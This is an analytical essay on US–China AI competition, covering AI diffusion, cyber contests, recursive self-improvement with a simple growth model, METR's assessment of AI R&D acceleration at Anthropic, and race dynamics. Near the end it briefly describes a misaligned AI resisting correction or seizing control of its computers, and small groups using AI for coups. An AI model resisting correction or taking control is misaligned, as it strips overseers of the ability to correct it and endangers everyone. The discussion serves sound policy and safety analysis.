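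Kahl and Mitre think America leads narrowly in AI models and is weaker elsewhere. China installs more industrial robots than any other country and has factories that run around the clock without workers. It also offers cheap AI systems to developing countries that American companies neglect. They propose tax credits and grants to bring AI into American manufacturing, and far more spending on retraining.

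They and Ding agree that using a technology matters more than inventing it, but they disagree about which country is ahead in using it, partly because they look at different industries. Ding's evidence comes mostly from software and office computing, where America is strong, while theirs comes mostly from factories. Services make up a much larger share of the American economy than manufacturing does, so robots may matter less to America's total output than to its ability to produce weapons.

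Use and invention are not entirely separate, because both require computing power. Kahl's later essay in Foreign Affairs estimates that American companies control about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10 percent. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the 2026 investment plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion, against more than $53 billion over three years for Alibaba. Training models takes some of this capacity, and so does answering customers' requests. Chips resemble the generators of 1912 in that widespread use depends on them, and a country that is short of them will find it hard to spread AI widely, even if it opens many pilot bases. Limits on chip sales may therefore slow China's use of AI as well as its research.

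China gets more from its smaller share than one might expect, because its developers have concentrated on models that are cheap to run. Kahl expects America to lead in the most advanced services and China to lead in putting cheaper AI into machines and selling it abroad.

The military comparison is just as uncertain. Ding and Dafoe would look for the country whose armed forces have the best links to a wide pool of AI engineers. Kahl and Mitre give China the advantage because its government can require companies to work with the military, while the Pentagon buys slowly and often lacks early access to new models. *Engines of Power* cites 2013 research that found weak links between China's military and civilian technology sectors. Xi Jinping has since made joining the two sectors a national priority, but outsiders cannot easily tell how well he has succeeded.

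Wei and Solingen suggest a reason AI might not fit Ding's theory at all. If AI replaces workers quickly enough, its own ability to do the work could drive its diffusion, and a country would depend less on training large numbers of engineers. Companies still need people who understand both the business and the software. If that changes, America will benefit less from its advantage in skilled staff and more from its advantage in chips.

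### Where second best may fail

Jason Furman told Sweet in an interview that he expects the United States and China to keep copying each other's discoveries. He thinks that having the best model makes its developer's shareholders rich but otherwise matters mainly in cybersecurity and military espionage.

This is because these are direct contests, in which an attacker and a defender each try to find what the other has missed. A hospital with the second-best model, by contrast, still gets most of the benefit, because its patients don't recover any more slowly when another hospital has a better one.

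Suppose both countries use a program with 100 serious flaws. The leader's model finds 80 of them, and the rival's model finds 60 of the same 80. Each country repairs the flaws it knows about in its own computers. The leader can still attack the rival through 20 flaws, but the rival, whose model found three-quarters as many, can't attack the leader through any.

Real contests are less one-sided than this example. Two models will find somewhat different flaws, and many organisations take months to install a repair. When a software company publishes a repair, it protects its customers in both countries and shows everyone where the flaw was. But the real gap in ability is wider than in the example. In the government hacking tests of July 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model scored less than half as high as the top American models.

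There was a similar exception in the age of electricity. In January 1917 Germany sent a coded telegram offering Mexico an alliance against the United States. British codebreakers read it, and its publication helped bring America into the war. The advantage was temporary, because Britain had no monopoly on telegraphy or codebreaking and Germany could change its codes, but it was worth more than years of superiority in electric lighting.

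A short lead in AI could matter in the same way, especially if it came during a crisis. Once the rival's model improved, the rival would find and repair the remaining 20 flaws. By then the leader might have copied years of military plans or hidden programs inside the rival's networks, and repairing the flaws would not remove those programs.

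## When AI speeds up AI research

Electricity helped to build better generators, since General Electric drove the machines in its Schenectady works with electric motors, but engineers still had to design the improvements. AI models now write much of the code that developers use to train the next models, and they run some of the experiments. In recursive self-improvement, AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, which then speeds up the research further. If this effect is strong enough, a lead in AI could grow over time, whereas leads in electricity shrank.

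In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing to break German codes, wrote that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

### From self-improvement to lasting dominance

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called lasting dominance a "decisive strategic advantage", which he defined as technological and other advantages great enough to allow "complete world domination". Having the best products or the strongest army falls well short of this. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it either lacked such an advantage or chose not to use it.

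Bostrom thought the outcome would depend mainly on how quickly AI went from human level to superintelligence. He expected the leader in a technological race to be a few months to a few years ahead of the next project. If the transition took days or weeks, the leader would probably finish it before anyone else had started. If it took decades, several projects would probably go through it at the same time.

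Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a cautious version of the argument in a January 2025 essay on export controls. He wrote that a temporary lead might become a durable one, because AI can eventually help to make smarter AI. The full argument has five steps:

1. AI takes over most of the work of AI research.
2. Each improvement speeds up later ones by more than enough to make up for the growing difficulty of finding them.
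3. This continues until the leader's AI is far beyond human ability, without a shortage of chips, power or data stopping it.
4. Rivals cannot copy the leader's advances, or make their own, soon enough to matter.
5. The leader keeps control of its AI and uses it to stop rivals from ever catching up.

If each step were 80 percent likely, given the ones before it, the chance of lasting dominance would be about 33 percent. The first three steps alone could give a country a large temporary advantage.

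### How a lead could grow

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how much depends on whether improvements speed each other up. Let A be the leader's capability, which grows at the rate dA/dt = cA^φ. The constant c sets the initial speed. The exponent φ (phi) sets how strongly present capability speeds up further progress, after allowing for improvements becoming harder to find. The leader starts at A = 1 with c = 0.1, and a follower goes through the same process one year later.

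After t years, the leader's capability is (1 + 0.05t)² if φ = 0.5, e^(0.1t) if φ = 1, and 1/(1 − 0.1t) if φ = 2. Dividing each by its value a year earlier gives the leader's capability as a multiple of the follower's.

| Year | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 | φ = 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.103 | 1.105 | 1.111 |
| 5 | 1.085 | 1.105 | 1.200 |
| 9 | 1.073 | 1.105 | 2.000 |
| 9.9 | 1.070 | 1.105 | 11.000 |

When φ is 0.5, each doubling of capability takes longer than the last, and the ratio shrinks towards 1. When φ is 1, capability doubles every 6.9 years and the leader stays about 10.5 percent ahead. When φ is 2, the first doubling takes five years, the second two and a half, and the third fifteen months. Capability would become infinite at year 10, which is impossible, so the model must fail before then.

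In all three cases, even when φ is 2, the follower reaches each of the leader's levels exactly one year later. The lead becomes permanent only if the leader uses that year to stop the follower, so the argument depends on its last step.

The model leaves out leakage, the copying and imitation that kept electrical leads short. Suppose copying alone would halve the gap between leader and follower every year. If φ is 1, the leader's advantage falls from 10 percent to about 5 percent after one year and 2.4 percent after two. If φ is 2, self-improvement eventually widens the gap faster than copying closes it, but very late. The leader would be twice as capable as the follower at 10 times its starting level without copying, but with copying it has to reach about 10,000 times that level, which happens less than nine hours before its capability in the model becomes infinite. A moderate amount of leakage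 can therefore prevent dominance in practice, even when self-improvement is very strong.

The model also leaves out limits on chips and power, and any interference between the two sides. A leader could sabotage its rival's data centres, but a rival that expected to lose could strike first. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states would sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, first with cyberattacks and later perhaps by bombing data centres. The paper came out six weeks after Wang bought his advertisement about winning the AI war. Arbel and Tokson add that even very advanced AI might not neutralise an opponent's nuclear weapons, since many of China's nuclear systems are not on networks that an attacker could reach.

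### Research at Anthropic

The best evidence on how strongly AI speeds up AI research comes from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, studied internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

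METR measured this with Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index, which includes unreleased models. Since October 2025, scores had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

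METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause, but thought other factors had contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of model training, but Anthropic's researchers had seen "signs of life" that suggested it might soon.

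Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could speed up other developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists other limitations that METR disclosed. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety, and one member of METR's team had declined a job offer from the company.

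Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which the company crosses if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

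Doubling the rate of AI progress requires far more than doubling the speed of researchers, as Ajeya Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra is a METR researcher, but she wrote in a personal capacity and did not work on the assessment. Models improve because developers use more training compute and find more efficient methods. If the two used to contribute equally, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of progress in methods grows with the square root of labour, so tripling that rate takes nine times as much labour.

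Cotra's own range is four to nine times, which she raises to perhaps ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, but such reports deserve caution. In a METR trial published in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20 percent faster when it had slowed them by 19 percent. The tools are far better now, but people may still be poor judges of their own speed.

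Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, doubts METR's figure of 80 percent. He points out that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong reason to buy them more research compute, the computing power used for experiments rather than for training finished models. He takes progress in methods to be proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45, so tripling labour alone makes progress 1.8 times as fast, while tripling both inputs makes it three times as fast. After allowing for extra research compute, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

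His objection matters for the growth model because AI can supply more labour almost at once, but not more chips. If much of the acceleration came from buying chips, the headline figure overstates the strength of self-improvement. But a company with more money could then pull ahead by buying more chips.

### Longer tasks and better predictions

METR also measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold in a year. Public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

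Models did worse at tasks that require judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models most easily on tasks that a computer can mark, such as code and mathematics, but nobody can judge the choice of a new research direction until months later. If people must keep making those choices, they may become the slowest part of research, much as code review already is for some programmers.

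More evidence comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text before it learns to follow instructions. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the losses of 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, measured on OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast.

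This sudden change may have little to do with self-improvement. The LessWrong user gw (2026) notes in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI combined a backlog of ordinary human research with computing power it should have used earlier. If so, the fall should slow once the backlog runs out, whereas strong self-improvement should keep it going.

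OpenAI's record supports part of gw's account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining loss barely changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, even though the models became much more capable. OpenAI made nearly all that progress in later training. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small.

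Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, OpenAI's later reasoning model. Their losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on capability and o3 scored 149. Capability indexes have not shown the jump that appears in OpenAI's losses. On 5 December, METR researchers hypothesised that this might be because models differ in how well they use longer outputs (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

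AI progress has sped up before for a reason other than self-improvement. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models arrived. Progress on the fourth, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, did not speed up. A new training method can speed up progress for a year or two without making the next method easier to find.

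None of this has yet widened the gap between companies. The leading American developers still catch up with one another quickly, and the best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind. But as progress speeds up, the same delay means a larger gap in capability. If the pace doubles, a rival three months behind will trail by as much as a rival six months behind did before.

That difference looks larger or smaller depending on the scale. At 14 points a year, three months is 3.5 points on Epoch AI's index. When time horizons double every 3.6 months, a model three months ahead can complete tasks about 1.8 times as long. The exponent φ in the growth model also depends on the scale, and is 0 for steady growth in points and 1 for regular doubling. So anyone who reads φ off a chart would also have to know what the leader could do with its extra capability before concluding that one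 company will dominate.

### Diminishing returns, chips and rivals

Arbel and Tokson accept that self-improvement could produce a durable lead if it makes growth exponential, but see good reasons to doubt that it will. Technologies normally bring diminishing returns, and AI developers have had to multiply their computing power for each gain of the same size. In the growth model, even exponential growth would only preserve the leader's percentage advantage. That advantage would increase only if growth were faster than exponential.

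The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues documented diminishing returns in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They calculated that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Chips still improved exponentially for decades because the industry kept hiring. AI could add research labour much faster than any industry can hire people, so the growing difficulty of research does not by itself rule out an explosion. Whether one happens depends on whether the extra labour grows faster than the difficulty.

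Chips are a harder limit, because a thousand AI researchers sharing one data centre would spend much of their time waiting for experiments to finish. They might design better experiments or better chips, but a chip factory takes years to build and relies on machines that only ASML sells. Arbel and Tokson expect hardware, industrial capacity and electricity to become the final bottlenecks, and think competitors of American companies may have the advantage in these areas.

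Their main example is exaggerated. China added about 430 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, roughly a third of the American grid's total, rather than more than all of it, as they write. This was still several times what the United States added that year. China has the advantage in electricity, but the United States has it in chips, and American companies control most of the world's AI computing power. A chip shortage would slow the leader's self-improvement, but it could slow the follower's even more.

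Arbel and Tokson also expect competitors to catch up soon after their own systems begin to improve themselves. This expectation is too optimistic if growth is faster than exponential, because a follower that starts the same process a year later falls further behind in capability. It is more plausible if knowledge keeps leaking to competitors, or if everyone's growth slows as easy improvements run out. For now, other developers can also buy access to the leader's model and use it to speed up their own research.

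Forecasters disagree about how soon any of this might happen. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data. His projection has Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027 and research plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. Both extrapolations assume that no new bottleneck appears. METR found no obvious one for the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), though Anthropic redacted the details.

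Ege Erdil, an AI researcher known for slower forecasts, has argued that progress depends too heavily on computing power and data for research labour alone to cause an intelligence explosion. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

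Erdil's forecast is much slower than Cotra's extrapolation, but a one-in-five chance is still high for an event with such consequences. METR's estimate is also well short of an explosion. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten people with strong forecasting records, defined rapid acceleration as making more than three years' worth of progress, at the earlier rate, in a single year.

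### Models that stay inside the company

Edison could make money from his lamp only by selling it, and then competitors could buy one and take it apart. An AI developer can benefit from a model without selling it, by using it to do research. If the developer keeps the model in-house, rivals cannot distil it or use it to improve their own.

Developers already have models that outsiders cannot use. Mowshowitz notes that including Anthropic's most recent internal models raised the estimate of the company's acceleration from about 1.7 times to 1.9. OpenAI's record of pretraining loss includes an internal model well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who thinks AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times the computing power of ordinary users. That figure is a loose guess, but a company could clearly get far more research out of the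 same model by running thousands of copies for weeks.

Measurements like Raschka's compare followers with the best publicly available model, so they could miss a growing gap. If the leader held its models back for nine months, a follower three months behind the best public model would be a year behind the leader's best model. The follower may also have unreleased models, which would make the true gap smaller than a year.

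However, a company that kept its models secret and stopped selling them would lose its customers to competitors and need investors or a government to pay its computing bill. A developer is more likely to sell one model while using a stronger one for research. This keeps its income and gives it a head start, but only until it releases the stronger model or a rival matches it.

Developers do not always choose secrecy, either. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's losses would give competitors a clearer picture of its position, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published his company's losses in return in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Rivals can use the figures to see how fast each company is moving, but not to learn how to train its models, which would help them most.

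### A race that nobody wins

A dynamo could electrocute a worker, but it could not pursue a goal of its own, as a highly capable AI might if its developers failed to align it. The AI might resist correction or take control of the computers it ran on, and if people could not stop it, the company and country that built it would lose along with everyone else. Arbel and Tokson compare deploying a superintelligence before anyone can reliably align it to stockpiling nuclear weapons before inventing safeguards against accidental detonation.

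Finishing first is therefore worth little to a country that loses control of its AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful country has a 50 percent chance of finishing first and, if it does, a 10 percent risk of losing control. Its chance of finishing first and staying in control is 45 percent. If hurrying raises its chance of finishing first to 70 percent but raises the risk of losing control to 40 percent, the combined chance falls to 42 percent. A small enough increase in the risk would favour hurrying. The comparison also leaves out the rival, which may hurry too and lose control of an AI that harms both countries.

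In his Astral Codex Ten essay, Alexander argues that a take-off fast enough to produce a winner would also be the most dangerous kind. He describes an extreme case in which China has a six-month lead and gains fusion power and starships overnight. If an AI changed that quickly, its developers would have no chance to find the faults in one version before the next replaced it. Alexander writes that everyone he knows who believes in take-offs this fast also expects them to end in disaster. He doubts they will happen, because computing power is often the limiting resource.

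The growth model supports his reasoning. When φ is 2, the leader is eleven times as capable as the follower at year 9.9, but its next doubling takes 18 days and the one after that takes nine. As growth accelerates, the gap widens and the time to test each version shrinks. A country could hardly have both the full advantage of a sudden take-off and years to make it safe.

People who want to stay ahead reply that a lead can be useful even without an overnight take-off. At year 9 in the model, the leader is twice as capable as the follower, and the leader's next doubling still takes six months. Developers could do a lot of testing in that time, and a country twice as capable as its rival might have a large military advantage. Alexander's argument works best against people who expect AI to be an ordinary technology or to cause an instant explosion in capability, and is weaker against those who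 expect several years' worth of progress in one year.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a comfortable lead would make AI safer because the leader could slow down at the most dangerous point. A country two years ahead could spend six months on safety and still be first, which would be impossible with a lead of two months. This is a good reason to want a lead, but being ahead improves safety only if the leader actually slows down instead of hurrying to protect its lead.

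Pachocki proposed a way to slow AI development without relying on one company's lead. Developers would adopt common limits on pretraining loss and other measures, and would cross each one only after getting better at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan agrees that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but sees drawbacks in using pretraining loss as the limit. Companies could put more effort into later training, which pretraining loss does not measure, or use the waiting time to find better methods. A limit would also have to apply to rival developers, or they would take the lead.

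Alexander accepts one argument for racing, which is that if somebody worked out how to align a superintelligence, he would want the people who cared about aligning it to finish first. But he thinks it would matter much less which government or company they belonged to, because a superintelligence under human control would create so much wealth that nobody would need to fight over it. He asks why a ruler who could not be overthrown would bother to put people in camps.

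*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives a reason to care who is in charge. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse to obey. A small group that controlled enough capable AI could do without most of them. The group might be generous, as Alexander expects, but if it were not, nobody could do anything about it.
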